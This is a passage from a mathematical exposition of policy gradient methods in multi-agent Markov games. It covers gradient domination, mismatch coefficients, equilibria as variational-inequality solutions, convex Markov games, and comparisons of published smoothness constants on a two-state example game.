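over all steps t. The values cancel in pairs except for Vᵢ(s₀), so the sum is the discounted reward minus Vᵢ(s₀), and its expectation is the left-hand side. But given the state and player i's action, the expected value of the bracket is the advantage of that action. Weighting the advantages by how often π′ leads to each state and action gives the right-hand side.

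Kakade and Langford proved the lemma for a single player. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2022) extends it to n players by treating the other players as part of the environment, which is possible while their policies stay fixed.

### The policy gradient

The gradient follows from the lemma by making the change small. Let πᵢ′ = πᵢ + ηδ, where the entries of δ sum to zero in every state. The inner sum is then η Σ δ(s,aᵢ) Qᵢ(s,aᵢ), since the advantages average to zero under πᵢ and the constant Vᵢ(s) drops out. Dividing by η and letting η go to zero turns d′ into d, which gives the policy gradient formula:

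∂Vᵢ/∂πᵢ(aᵢ|s) = d(s) Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) / (1−γ).

For normalised values the factor 1/(1−γ) disappears. The argument fixes the gradient only up to an additive constant in each state, because it considers only changes that keep the probabilities summing to one. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues point out in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that the partial derivatives themselves involve Qᵢ, not the advantage. A projected gradient step is the same with either, because adding the same number to every entry of a vector doesn't change which point of the simplex is nearest.

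### Gradient domination

The lemma weights the old policy's advantages by the new policy's visits, while the gradient weights them by the old policy's visits. Comparing the two sets of weights gives gradient domination.

The largest gain that the gradient predicts for player i is

maxπ̃ᵢ ⟨∇ᵢVᵢ(π), π̃ᵢ − πᵢ⟩ = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d(s) max_{aᵢ} advᵢ(s,aᵢ),

because the best change to first order is to play the action with the highest advantage in every state. The actual gain from switching to πᵢ′ satisfies

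Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d′(s) max_{aᵢ} advᵢ(s,aᵢ).

The highest advantage in a state is never negative, since the average is zero. Replacing d′(s) by d(s) times the largest ratio d′/d can therefore only increase the sum, and so

Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ maxₛ d′(s)/d(s) · maxπ̃ᵢ ⟨∇ᵢVᵢ(π), π̃ᵢ − πᵢ⟩.

The mismatch coefficient C is the largest value of this ratio over all players i and profiles π, where πᵢ′ is a best response to π₋ᵢ. If there are several best responses, we use the one with the smallest ratio. A player's possible gain is then at most C times the gain its gradient predicts. Normalising the values does not change C, because it scales both sides of the inequality equally.

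The two-state game at (0.5, 0.5) shows the inequality at work. Without normalisation, player 1's value from G is 4.490. Playing C once in G gives 4.673 and playing D gives 4.306, so C has an advantage of 0.184. In B all advantages are zero. Player 1 currently spends a share d(G) = 0.408 of the time in G, and would spend d′(G) = 0.5 there under its best response, which is to always play C. On the normalised scale:

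| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain the gradient predicts | 0.408 × 0.184 | 0.0750 |
| Actual gain from the best response | 0.5 × 0.184 | 0.0918 |
| Actual gain divided by predicted gain | 0.0918 / 0.0750 | 1.225 |
| Ratio of visits to G | 0.5 / 0.408 | 1.225 |

The inequality holds with equality here because only one state has a non-zero advantage.

Agarwal and colleagues proved gradient domination for one player. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) used it for two-player zero-sum games. Zhang and colleagues proved it for n players with arbitrary rewards.

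### The size of the mismatch coefficient

Since d′(s) is at most 1 and d(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s),

C ≤ 1 / ((1−γ) minₛ μ(s)).

In the two-state game, this bound is 20. The true value is 0.909/0.345 ≈ 2.64, attained when player 2 always plays C and player 1 switches from D to C.

Some analyses take the largest ratio over all pairs of policies, not just best responses. In the two-state game this ratio is 7.2, because a player who leaves (1,1) for D raises the time spent in B from 0.091 to 0.655. Daskalakis and colleagues measure visits relative to the initial distribution, and describe a five-state game in which the all-pairs ratio is infinite even though the best-response ratio is finite.

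C is infinite when some profile never reaches a state that every best response would reach. The gradient can then miss a large gain. Suppose a single player starts in one room and can stay or leave for a second room, from which it cannot return. In the second room, "take" earns 1 per step and "wait" earns nothing. If the player always stays and would always wait, its gradient gives no direction of improvement. Leaving earns nothing because the player would then wait, and changing its policy in the second room has no effect because it never gets there. Yet leaving and then taking would earn a normalised value of 0.9 at γ = 0.9.

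If play starts in the second room with probability 0.001, C is finite and the gradient predicts a gain of 0.001 from taking, but the best response gains 0.9001, about 900 times as much. An initial distribution that covers every state rules out false solutions, but if the probability of starting in some state is very small, the gradients can still be almost useless.

Long chains of states produce the same effect even when the player tries every action. Agarwal and colleagues study a chain with four actions per state and a reward only at the far end. Play always starts at the near end, and the discount factor rises with the chain's length. Suppose a policy gives every action positive probability, but gives the action needed to reach the reward a probability below 1/4 in every state. For a chain of 602 states, their result implies that the exact gradient has length below 10⁻⁷¹, although the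 policy falls short of the optimum by about 1/8 or more on the normalised scale. Better sampling wouldn't help, because the gradient has no sampling error.

For ordinary rewards, one remedy is to train from an initial distribution other than the one of interest. Gradient domination still holds if d′ is computed from the distribution of interest and d from the training distribution. A player who always starts in one state can therefore train from many, if it has a simulator that allows this.

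### Equilibria as solutions of the variational inequality

When C is finite, a profile π* solves the variational inequality

⟨v(π*), π − π*⟩ ≤ 0 for every profile π

exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose first that π* is an equilibrium. If player i moves a fraction η of the way from πᵢ* to another policy πᵢ, its value doesn't rise. Dividing the change in value by η and letting η go to zero gives ⟨∇ᵢVᵢ(π*), πᵢ − πᵢ*⟩ ≤ 0, and adding these inequalities over the players gives the variational inequality. This half of the proof works for any differentiable payoffs.

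Conversely, suppose that π* solves the inequality. Applying it to a π that differs from π* only in player i's policy shows that player i has no first-order gain from deviating. By gradient domination, player i's actual gain is at most C times the largest first-order gain, which is zero, so π* is a Nash equilibrium.

The same argument covers approximate solutions. If ⟨v(π*), π − π*⟩ ≤ ε for every π, each player's predicted gain is at most ε, so π* is a Cε-Nash equilibrium. In the two-state game, an approximate solution with ε = 0.001 is therefore a 0.00264-equilibrium, while the general bound on C guarantees only a 0.02-equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) uses the equivalence to treat a general stochastic game as a continuous game in which every first-order stationary point is an equilibrium.

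It also yields a short proof that equilibria exist. Brouwer's theorem says that every continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. The set of profiles is compact and convex, so it remains to check that the projected gradient map

π ↦ Proj( π + η v(π) )

is continuous. Values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, with denominators that are never zero, so v is continuous. Projection onto a convex set is continuous too, since it never moves two points further apart. The map therefore has a fixed point. Its fixed points are the solutions of the variational inequality, and these are the equilibria if μ gives every state positive probability. If μ doesn't, we can run the argument with a uniform initial distribution instead. The resulting equilibrium is Markov perfect, so it is also an equilibrium under μ.

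Barakat and colleagues give this proof. Unlike Fink's argument, it doesn't use best-response sets, so it is easier to extend to other payoffs. It doesn't show that iterating the map converges to the fixed point.

### Payoffs that are not sums of rewards

Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, allow each player a utility

uᵢ(π) = Fᵢ(λᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where Fᵢ is continuous, and concave in the player's own occupancy measure λᵢ. A linear Fᵢ gives an ordinary Markov game. Other choices express goals that no fixed reward can. The entropy −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ favours exploration, because it is largest when the player spreads its time evenly over states and actions. A penalty for distance from an expert's occupancy measure favours imitation.

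Barakat and colleagues define a general utility Markov game, in which Fᵢ may depend on all players' occupancy measures and must be differentiable and jointly concave in them. For example, a team of patrolling robots may want its average occupancy measure to match a target. Letting Fᵢ depend on the other players' measures adds no generality, although Barakat and colleagues present these games as a strict extension of convex Markov games. Another player's measure is λⱼ(s,aⱼ) = d(s)πⱼ(aⱼ|s), and d(s) is the sum of λᵢ(s,aᵢ) over aᵢ. For fixed π₋ᵢ, all the measures are therefore linear functions of λᵢ, so a function jointly concave in all of them is concave in λᵢ alone.

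The proof of the performance difference lemma no longer works with such utilities because it relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Entropy has no such equation, because the benefit of visiting a state depends on how often the players visit it at other times.

Pseudo-rewards get around this. At the current profile π, define

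r̂ᵢ(s,aᵢ) = ∂Fᵢ/∂λᵢ(s,aᵢ),

the rate at which utility rises with time spent on that state and action. For entropy, the pseudo-reward is −ln λᵢ(s,aᵢ) − 1, which is 3.6 for a pair that takes up 1% of the time and −0.3 for one that takes up half. If we freeze these numbers, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process with rewards r̂ᵢ, in which the Bellman equation holds. Let W be the normalised value in this frozen problem. Gradient domination then takes three steps:

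1. A concave function lies below its tangent, so uᵢ(π′) − uᵢ(π) ≤ W(π′) − W(π).
2. Gradient domination for ordinary rewards bounds W(π′) − W(π) by the largest ratio d′/d times the gain that the gradient of W predicts.
3. By the chain rule, W and uᵢ have the same gradient at π.

The possible gain in uᵢ is therefore at most C times the gain estimated from its gradient, where C is now defined using best responses for the utilities uᵢ. The equivalence between equilibria and solutions of the variational inequality follows as before, as does the policy gradient formula, with Qᵢ computed from the pseudo-rewards. Barakat and colleagues include a factor 1/(1−γ) in this formula, but they use normalised measures, and the factor is correct only for unnormalised ones.

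However, learning becomes less independent when player i's utility depends on the other players' occupancy measures, because the player can't compute its pseudo-rewards from its own experience. In the algorithm of Barakat and colleagues, the players send each other estimates of their occupancy measures in every round.

### Existence and its limits in convex Markov games

In convex Markov games, the best-response sets that Fink's proof relies on are convex in occupancy measures, but Gemp and colleagues show that they need not be convex in policies, because averaging two policies doesn't average their occupancy measures. Kakutani's theorem therefore doesn't apply, so Gemp and colleagues use a theorem of Debreu, which requires only that the sets be contractible, meaning that one can shrink them continuously to a point.

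The Brouwer proof is simpler but needs continuous gradients. Entropy's gradient isn't continuous, because its pseudo-reward grows without limit as λᵢ(s,aᵢ) approaches zero. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm would fix this. The proof by Gemp and colleagues covers entropy without this change, since it needs only continuous utilities.

Barakat and colleagues also claim that these games always have a Markov perfect equilibrium, and that every equilibrium under an initial distribution with full support is one. Both claims are true for ordinary rewards but false for general concave utilities, even with one player. Suppose a player chooses at every step which of two states to enter next, and its utility is −(d(1) − ½)², so that it wants to spend half its time in state 1. Let p and q be the probabilities with which it chooses state 1 from state 1 and from state 2. At γ = 0.9, the flow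 constraint gives d(1) = ½ exactly when

p + q = (0.5 − 0.1μ(1)) / 0.45.

The sum must be 0.889 if play starts in state 1 and 1.111 if it starts in state 2, so no stationary policy is optimal from both. The proof fails because it constructs a separate limiting policy for each starting state and then treats them as a single policy. For the same reason, with such utilities, training from one initial distribution may not produce a policy that is optimal for another. For example, the policy p = q = 0.5 is optimal and has zero gradient when both starting states are equally likely, but it isn't optimal from state 1.

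### Hidden concavity

A function has hidden concavity if it is concave after an invertible change of variables. In a convex Markov game, each player's utility has this property when the other players' policies are fixed and play reaches every state. The utility is concave in the player's occupancy measure λᵢ, which ranges over a convex polytope, but generally not in the player's policy πᵢ.

This gives a second route to gradient domination. Let λᵢ* be the occupancy measure of a best response πᵢ*, with state visits d*, and move from λᵢ towards λᵢ* in a straight line. After a fraction α of the way, the policy in state s is a weighted average of πᵢ and πᵢ*, with weights proportional to (1−α)d(s) and αd*(s). At the start, it therefore moves towards πᵢ* at the rate d*(s)/d(s). The utility is concave along the line, so its initial slope is at least the whole gain from πᵢ to πᵢ*:

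gain ≤ Σₛ d*(s)/d(s) · ⟨gradient in state s, πᵢ*(·|s) − πᵢ(·|s)⟩.

Bounding the ratios by their maximum gives gradient domination with the same mismatch coefficient C as before. Geometrically, C therefore measures how fast a policy has to change when its occupancy measure moves in a straight line.

Kalogiannis and colleagues use hidden convexity in this way for two-player zero-sum games, but they bound the rate instead of calculating it. They take the Lipschitz constant 2/((1−γ) minₛ μ(s)) of the map from occupancy measures to policies and multiply it by √2, the largest possible distance between two measures. Their inequality reads

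(1−γ) minₛ μ(s) / (2√2) · gain ≤ gain that the gradient predicts.

The constant that replaces C is therefore 2√2/((1−γ) minₛ μ(s)). In the two-state game it equals 56.6, while the general bound on C is 20 and C itself is 2.64. The 2026 proof by Barakat and colleagues gives a tighter bound because it keeps the ratio of visits for the particular best response being considered.

Standard results on gradient ascent control the predicted gain only for policy changes of length at most 1. Extending the resulting bound to all policies can multiply it by √(2S), the diameter of one player's policy set. The straight-line argument from the geometric view avoids that factor. The initial velocity of the policy has length at most √2/((1−γ) minₛ μ(s)), because the entries of d* sum to one. Dividing the velocity by this bound gives a permitted change of length at most 1, so the gain is at most √2/((1−γ) minₛ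 μ(s)) times the largest predicted gain over such changes.

Hidden concavity also explains why Kalogiannis and colleagues regularise in occupancy measures. Subtracting a multiple of ‖λᵢ‖² makes the utility strongly concave in λᵢ, which strengthens gradient domination.

### Poor equilibria and non-monotone operators

With a single decision-maker, gradient domination implies that every policy that is a stationary point is globally optimal. With several players, it compares a policy profile only with profiles that change one player's policy, so poor equilibria, such as (0,0) in the two-state game, are also solutions. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) stress this contrast with two-player zero-sum games, in which all equilibria give the same value, in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*.

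Gradient steps can also converge to the worse equilibrium. In the original game, they do not converge to (0,0) if both players start with a positive probability of choosing C, because both gradients then point towards more C. They can if G also persists with probability 0.2 when both players choose D. Player 1's gradient then has the same sign as 1.2p₂ − 0.2, and player 2's has the same sign as 1.2p₁ − 0.2. If both probabilities start below 1/6, both players move towards D and end at (0,0), which is worth 0.394, while (1,1) is still worth 0.909.

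The equivalence doesn't make the operator F = −v monotone either. The original two-state game violates monotonicity in the same way as the earlier one-state coordination game. With normalised values, the inner product for (1,1) and (0,0) is −2.98. Convergence theorems for monotone variational inequalities therefore don't apply to this game, even though its players have identical interests.

Gradient steps may also fail to reach an equilibrium even when every fixed point is one. In matching pennies, the only fixed point is for both players to toss a fair coin. If they start anywhere else and update simultaneously with the same fixed step size, each step takes them further from it until they reach the boundary. Giannou and colleagues therefore look at equilibria one at a time. They call π* stable if ⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0 at every other profile π near it, which is a local version of variational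 stability. If we ignore the irrelevant actions in B, (1,1) is stable in the original two-state game, but (0,0) is not. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies is not stable either.

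## Lipschitz and smoothness constants

The Lipschitz constant of the pseudo-gradient, which limits the safe step size, is at most proportional to the sum of the players' action counts and to the cube of the horizon. To prove this, we track how a change of policy alters the joint actions, then the states visited, then the Q-values, and finally the gradients.

### From policies to state visits

Suppose the players switch from π to π′ one after another. When player i switches, the probability of each joint action changes by πᵢ′(aᵢ|s) − πᵢ(aᵢ|s) times the probability of the other players' actions. The latter probabilities sum to one, so the total absolute change in the joint policy is exactly ‖πᵢ′(·|s) − πᵢ(·|s)‖₁. Adding up the n switches gives

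‖π′(·|s) − π(·|s)‖₁ ≤ Σᵢ ‖πᵢ′(·|s) − πᵢ(·|s)‖₁.

Let D be the largest value of the right-hand side in any state. In the two-state game, if both players lower their probability of C in G from 1 to 0.99, each player's policy changes by 0.02 and D is 0.04. The joint policy changes by 0.0398.

The flow constraints turn this into a bound on state visits, by the same argument as for independent chains. Let d and d′ be the visits under π and π′. Carrying their difference forward one step multiplies its size by at most γ, and the policy change adds at most γD. Hence

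‖d′ − d‖₁ ≤ γ‖d′ − d‖₁ + γD, so ‖d′ − d‖₁ ≤ γD/(1−γ).

The joint occupancy measure also depends on the action probabilities within each state, and their change adds at most D. The joint measure therefore changes by at most D/(1−γ) in total.

In the example, γD/(1−γ) is 0.36, but state visits change by only 0.057, because d(G) falls from 0.909 to 0.880. The bound allows a disturbance to persist for the whole horizon, whereas in this game half of the play in B returns to G at every step.

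### From state visits to gradients

The performance difference lemma also holds when all players change their policies at once, as Giannou and colleagues show for games with random stopping. It expresses the change in value as an average of

Σₐ [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] Qᵢ(s,a)

over the states that π′ visits, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). Here Qᵢ(s,a) is player i's value after the joint action a. The differences in the bracket sum to zero, and the Q-values lie in an interval of length 1/(1−γ), so the sum is at most D/(2(1−γ)). The value from any starting state therefore changes by at most D/(2(1−γ)²).

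Player i's own Q-values average Qᵢ(s,a) over the other players' actions, so they change both because future values change, which contributes at most γD/(2(1−γ)²), and because the weights in the average change, which contributes at most D/(2(1−γ)). The total change is at most D/(2(1−γ)²).

Player i's gradient has the entries d(s)Qᵢ(s,aᵢ)/(1−γ), so it changes through both factors. Adding the same number to all Q-values does not affect a projected step, so we can first subtract 1/(2(1−γ)) from each of them. Their absolute values are then at most 1/(2(1−γ)). Apart from the common factor 1/(1−γ), the change in the gradient has two parts:

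- The change in visits contributes a Euclidean length of at most √Aᵢ · γD/(2(1−γ)²).
- The change in Q-values contributes at most √Aᵢ · D/(2(1−γ)²).

Since γ < 1, their sum is at most √Aᵢ · D/(1−γ)². Multiplying by the common factor 1/(1−γ) gives a bound of √Aᵢ · D/(1−γ)³ for player i.

It remains to express D in terms of Euclidean distance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, D is at most √(A₁+…+Aₙ) · ‖π′ − π‖₂. Squaring the players' bounds, adding them and taking the root produces the same square root again, so

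‖v(π′) − v(π)‖₂ ≤ (A₁ + … + Aₙ)/(1−γ)³ · ‖π′ − π‖₂.

This holds for unnormalised values and rewards in [0,1]. Normalising the values removes one factor of 1/(1−γ), the one in the policy gradient formula. The other two reflect the size of the Q-values and how long a disturbance can persist.

The action counts enter through two conversions between norms. A change in the visits to one state alters all Aᵢ gradient entries for that state, which gives a factor of √Aᵢ. A policy change of a given Euclidean length can move more probability when it is spread over more actions, which gives a factor of √(A₁+…+Aₙ). The number of players matters only through this sum, which is nA if every player has A actions.

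### One player's value

If only player i moves, there is a shorter derivation by second derivatives. Suppose player i's policy moves along a straight line in a direction u of length 1. Write the values from all states as a vector V, the expected immediate rewards as r and the transition matrix as P. The Bellman equation is then V = r + γPV. Both r and P are linear in player i's policy, so differentiating twice gives

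V″ = 2γPʹVʹ + γPV″, and hence V″ = 2γ(I − γP)⁻¹PʹVʹ.

The entries of V′ are at most √Aᵢ/(1−γ)². Multiplying by P′ increases the largest entry by a factor of at most √Aᵢ, and multiplying by (I − γP)⁻¹ by a factor of at most 1/(1−γ). The curvature of a player's value in its own policy is therefore at most

2γAᵢ/(1−γ)³,

for unnormalised values. This is the smoothness constant that Agarwal and colleagues use for a single player. It vanishes at γ = 0, as it should, because a player's payoff in a one-shot game is linear in its own strategy.

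Leonardos and colleagues consider games with a potential, a common function that changes by the same amount as a player's own value when only that player changes policy. In the two-state game, the shared value is a potential. Their smoothness constant for the potential is 2nγA_max/(1−γ)³, where A_max is the largest number of actions any player has. This constant is n times the largest one-player constant.

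The smoothness constant 2nγA_max/(1−γ)³ is too small when γ is small and there are several players. Suppose two players in a one-shot game each earn 1 if both play C and 0 otherwise. If pᵢ is the probability that player i plays C, the potential p₁p₂ is curved when both players move, but the constant is zero at γ = 0. This curvature is missing from the second-derivative argument because r and P involve products of the policies when several players move, so their second derivatives don't vanish. The constant is valid for γ ≥ 1/3, because the derivation from state visits gives (1+γ)(A₁+…+Aₙ)/(2(1−γ)³) before we round γ up to 1, and for such γ this is at most 2nγA_max/(1−γ)³.

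### Why the action counts add

Players with a common reward could also act as a single agent that chooses the joint action. This agent has A₁A₂⋯Aₙ actions, so the one-player constant applies with that product in place of Aᵢ. The table compares the two constants for players with ten actions each, at γ = 0.99 and with unnormalised values. Normalising the values divides every entry by 100.

| | 2 players | 10 players |
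|---|---|---|
| Independent players, 2nγA_max/(1−γ)³ | 4.0 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| One agent choosing joint actions, 2γA₁⋯Aₙ/(1−γ)³ | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |

With ten players, the safe step size for the single agent is a hundred million times smaller than for independent players, because a change spread over many actions has a small Euclidean length. Suppose the agent shifts a total probability of 1/2 from one half of its 10¹⁰ joint actions to the other half, in equal amounts. Each probability changes by 10⁻¹⁰, so the Euclidean length of the change is only 10⁻⁵, although the agent's behaviour has changed considerably. When an independent player shifts a probability of 1/2 among ten actions, the Euclidean length of the change is at least 0.316.

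The comparison is between guaranteed bounds in two different coordinate systems. It doesn't show that the single agent would need a hundred million times as many steps, or indicate which approach finds the better equilibrium.

### Published constants

Published constants bound different functions and follow different conventions. Those in the table all use Euclidean distance. "Direct" means that the variables are the action probabilities. The last column gives each constant for the two-state game on the normalised scale.

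| Source | Function | Variables | Constant | Normalised values? | Two-state game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | One player's value in its own policy | Direct | 2γAᵢ/(1−γ)³ | No | 360 |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Potential | Direct | 2nγA_max/(1−γ)³ | No | 720 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Potential | Direct | 2(A₁+…+Aₙ)/(1−γ)³ | No | 800 |
| Giannou and colleagues | Pseudo-gradient of any game | Direct | 3(A₁+…+Aₙ)/(1−γ)³ | No | 1,200 |
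| Barakat and colleagues | Pseudo-gradient with general utilities | Direct | β, given below | Yes | 3,394 |

The bound derived above, (A₁+…+Aₙ)/(1−γ)³, is 400 for the two-state game. Zhang and colleagues' constant is twice this bound, and centring the Q-values removes the extra factor of 2.

Giannou and colleagues allow rewards between −1 and 1, which doubles the range of the Q-values, and their stopping probability ζ replaces 1−γ. For such rewards, the argument above would give 2 where they have 3. Their proof compares one player's derivative at two profiles and splits the difference into three terms, for the changes in visits, the other players' action probabilities and Q-values. It bounds the total by the sum of three equal amounts, although the term for the other players' probabilities is smaller than the others by a factor of ζ.

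They also bound the length of the pseudo-gradient by (√A₁+…+√Aₙ)/ζ². Taking the square root of the sum of the players' squared bounds, instead of adding the bounds, would give √(A₁+…+Aₙ)/ζ². For ten players with ten actions each, this reduces the numerator from 31.6 to 10.

Besides limiting the step size, a smoothness constant can determine how large a quadratic term to add to make a non-convex problem convex. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, consider games in which the players minimise a potential while keeping a common cost below a limit. Both functions are non-convex in the policies. In each round, they add L‖π − πₜ‖² to both functions, where πₜ is the current profile and L is the functions' smoothness constant. Each original function curves downwards at a rate of at most L, and the added term curves upwards at a rate of 2L,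 so the resulting problem is strongly convex. If L is much larger than the true curvature, though, the added term dominates and keeps the players close to πₜ.

### General utilities

With utilities that are not sums of rewards, the pseudo-rewards themselves depend on the policies. This adds a second source of curvature. Suppose the pseudo-rewards are at most ℓ in absolute value and have Lipschitz constant K with respect to the occupancy measures and the other players' policies. The constant of Barakat and colleagues is then

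β = n^{3/2}(A₁+…+Aₙ)/(1−γ)² · ( 3ℓ + K[ (1 + nγ/(1−γ))√S + S ] ).

The term with ℓ corresponds to an ordinary Markov game. The term with K measures how much the pseudo-rewards change when the players' behaviour changes. Entropy has no finite ℓ or K because its pseudo-reward is unbounded near zero occupancy.

Two slips in the proof offset each other in the ℓ term. The policy gradient formula of Barakat and colleagues has an extra factor 1/(1−γ), which carries over to the constant and makes it too large. The last step of the calculation then drops a factor 1/(1−γ) from the ℓ term. The printed ℓ term is therefore correct for normalised measures, and the K term is larger than necessary but still valid.

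The factor n^{3/2} also has two sources. A factor n appears because the proof bounds n separate pseudo-rewards per player and adds the bounds, and the remaining √n appears because it adds the players' constants instead of their squares. In the two-state game, each player's utility can be written as the time spent in G, so ℓ = 1 and K = 0. The resulting constant is 3,394, which is 2√2 times the constant of Giannou and colleagues.

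The dependence on S comes from how the proof sums policy changes over states. A policy change in state s affects the occupancy measure only in proportion to the visits d(s), which sum to one. The proof replaces each d(s) by 1, then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the sum of the policy changes over all states by √S times a Euclidean distance. Keeping the weights d(s) removes √S from the first term in the square bracket.

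The S at the end of the bracket instead arises because Barakat and colleagues allow a utility to depend directly on the other players' policies and measure changes in those policies by summing over all states without weights. Some dependence on S is unavoidable with that assumption, but their lemma on product policies would give √S rather than S. In a game with 10,000 states, this would reduce the term from 10,000 to 100.

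Even without these refinements, β grows only with the sum of the action counts, although it contains higher powers of n than the constant for ordinary Markov games.

### Other norms and softmax policies

The action counts come from using Euclidean distance. If we instead measure policy changes by D, and gradient changes by the sum over states of the largest change over actions, the derivation needs neither conversion. Player i's gradient then changes by at most D/(1−γ)³. Analyses of projected gradient steps use Euclidean distance because the projection is Euclidean.

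Softmax policies remove the action counts in another way. Player i stores a real number θᵢ(s,a) for every state and action, and plays action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θᵢ(s,a)). Every choice of θᵢ gives a valid policy, so no projection is necessary.

If the entries of θᵢ for state s change at rates u(a), the probability of action a changes at the rate πᵢ(a|s)(u(a) − ū), where ū is the average of u under πᵢ(·|s). The absolute values of these rates sum to at most the standard deviation of u under πᵢ(·|s), which is at most half the range of u, and so at most ‖u‖₂/√2. So a change in θᵢ of given Euclidean length moves a bounded amount of probability, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of actions. With this bound, each √Aᵢ in the derivation becomes a constant, and the sum of action counts becomes the number of players.

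Jordan and colleagues mention an analysis of softmax policies in potential games by Zhang, Mei and colleagues. The smoothness constant for these policies is 6n/(1−γ)³ for unnormalised values, which does not depend on the number of actions. With ten players and γ = 0.99, it is 6 × 10⁷. Under direct parameterisation, the constant is 2nγA_max/(1−γ)³, which rises from about 2 × 10⁸ with ten actions per player to about 2 × 10¹⁰ with a thousand.

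A smaller constant doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because softmax gradients become small when a policy is almost deterministic. In the two-state game, the derivative with respect to θᵢ(G,C) is pᵢ(1−pᵢ) times the derivative with respect to pᵢ. At pᵢ = 0.01, this factor is about 0.01, even though a player moving toward C is still far from it.

### The occupancy map and its inverse

Methods that regularise in occupancy measures need constants for the map between policies and measures. Kalogiannis and colleagues state three of these constants for two players and normalised measures. The third column gives their values for the two-state game.

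| Map | Constant | Two-state game |
|---|---|---|
| Policies to joint occupancy measure | √S(A₁+A₂)/(1−γ)² | 566 |
| Gradient of that map | 2γ√S(A₁+A₂)^{3/2}/(1−γ)³ | 20,365 |
| One player's measure back to its policy | 2/((1−γ) minₛ μ(s)) | 40 |

The derivation from state visits gives a smaller constant for the first map. The joint measure changes by at most D/(1−γ) in total, and D is at most √(A₁+A₂) times the Euclidean distance between the policies. The constant is therefore at most √(A₁+A₂)/(1−γ), which is 20 in the two-state game. The map's actual rate of change near (1,1) is about 2.9.

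A factor of √S accounts for part of the difference between 566 and 20. Each entry of an occupancy measure is the normalised value of a game whose reward is 1 for that state and action and 0 otherwise. The first two constants in the table equal the corresponding constants for a single unnormalised value, √(A₁+A₂)/(1−γ)² and 2γ(A₁+A₂)/(1−γ)³, multiplied by √(S(A₁+A₂)). We would get this factor by assuming that S(A₁+A₂) entries all change by the maximum at once, which is impossible because the entries always sum to one. The bound on their total change uses this constraint.

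The same idea improves the constant for the gradient of the map. For any weights between −1 and 1, the weighted sum of the entries is the normalised value of a game with those weights as rewards. Its curvature is at most (1+γ)(A₁+A₂)/(1−γ)², or 760 in the two-state game. This bounds how fast the map's derivative in any one direction can change. Matrix norms that sum squares over all directions can give a larger number. The published constant also contains the factor γ that was a problem for potentials. It is zero at γ = 0, which is too small because the joint measure μ(s)π₁(a₁|s)π₂(a₂|s) isn't linear in the two policies together.

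The inverse map recovers the policy by dividing λᵢ(s,aᵢ) by d(s). If the entries for state s change by a total of δ in absolute value, the change in the numerator shifts the policy at s by at most δ/d(s), and the change in the denominator shifts it by at most another δ/d(s). Since d(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s), the inverse map is Lipschitz with constant 2/((1−γ) minₛ μ(s)) when changes are measured by sums of absolute values.

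For Euclidean distance, however, a factor of 2 is too small when a player has many actions. Suppose player i has ten actions in state s and always plays the first, and its new measure adds the same small amount ε to all ten entries. The measure moves by √10·ε in this state, while the policy moves by about √90·ε/d(s), so the ratio is 3/d(s). The additional time in s has to come from other states, but taking tiny amounts from very many of them adds almost nothing to the Euclidean distance between the measures. A factor of 1+√Aᵢ is always sufficient. The gradient domination inequality with the mismatch coefficient C avoids this problem because its proof doesn't use a Lipschitz constant for the inverse map.

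Unlike the forward constants, the inverse constant grows as the smallest initial state probability shrinks. If that probability is 10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.99, the published value is 2 × 10⁸. A small change in the occupancy measure can then correspond to a completely different policy in the least likely starting state.

### How loose the constants are

The two-state game is small enough to compute the true smoothness constant. Its normalised potential is

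0.5/(1.45 − 0.9p₁p₂).

At (1,1), the second derivative with respect to either probability is 4.87, and the mixed derivative is 6.36. The curvature is largest, at 4.87 + 6.36 = 11.22, when both probabilities change equally. A change of δ in pᵢ also changes the probability of D by −δ, so the policy moves by √2·δ. The curvature in policy coordinates is therefore half as large, at 5.61. All the second derivatives increase with p₁ and p₂, so no other profile has a larger curvature.

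The potential's constant 2nγA_max/(1−γ)³ is 7,200 for this game, or 720 on the normalised scale. This is 128 times the true value, so players who set their step size to its inverse take steps 128 times shorter than necessary.

Most of the difference comes from the horizon. The general bound allows a disturbance to the state to last for 1/(1−γ) = 10 steps. In the two-state game, when both players always play C, any difference between two state distributions halves at each step, so the discounted duration of a disturbance is only 1/(1 − 0.9·0.5) = 1.82 steps. The values of G and B also differ by 10 − 8.18 = 1.82, while the bound allows a difference of up to 10. Replacing both factors of 10 by 1.82 reduces 720 to 23.8.

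The remaining factor of about four arises because the bound sums the absolute changes in all action probabilities, which gives twice the probability that moves from one action to another. This overestimate by a factor of two enters twice, once for each player's change in a second derivative.

Making B harder to leave confirms the role of the horizon. The table shows the true smoothness constant of the normalised potential for different probabilities of returning from B to G. The general constant is 720 in every case.

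| Return probability | Initial distribution | True constant | 720 divided by true constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Even | 5.6 | 128 |
| 0.1 | Even | 34.8 | 21 |
| 0 | Even | 83.3 | 8.6 |
| 0 | Always G | 166.5 | 4.3 |

In the last row, the players lose all future rewards after a single mistake, and the general constant is too large by a factor of only 4.3. The bound (A₁+…+Aₙ)/(1−γ)³ gives 400 on the normalised scale, 2.4 times the true value.

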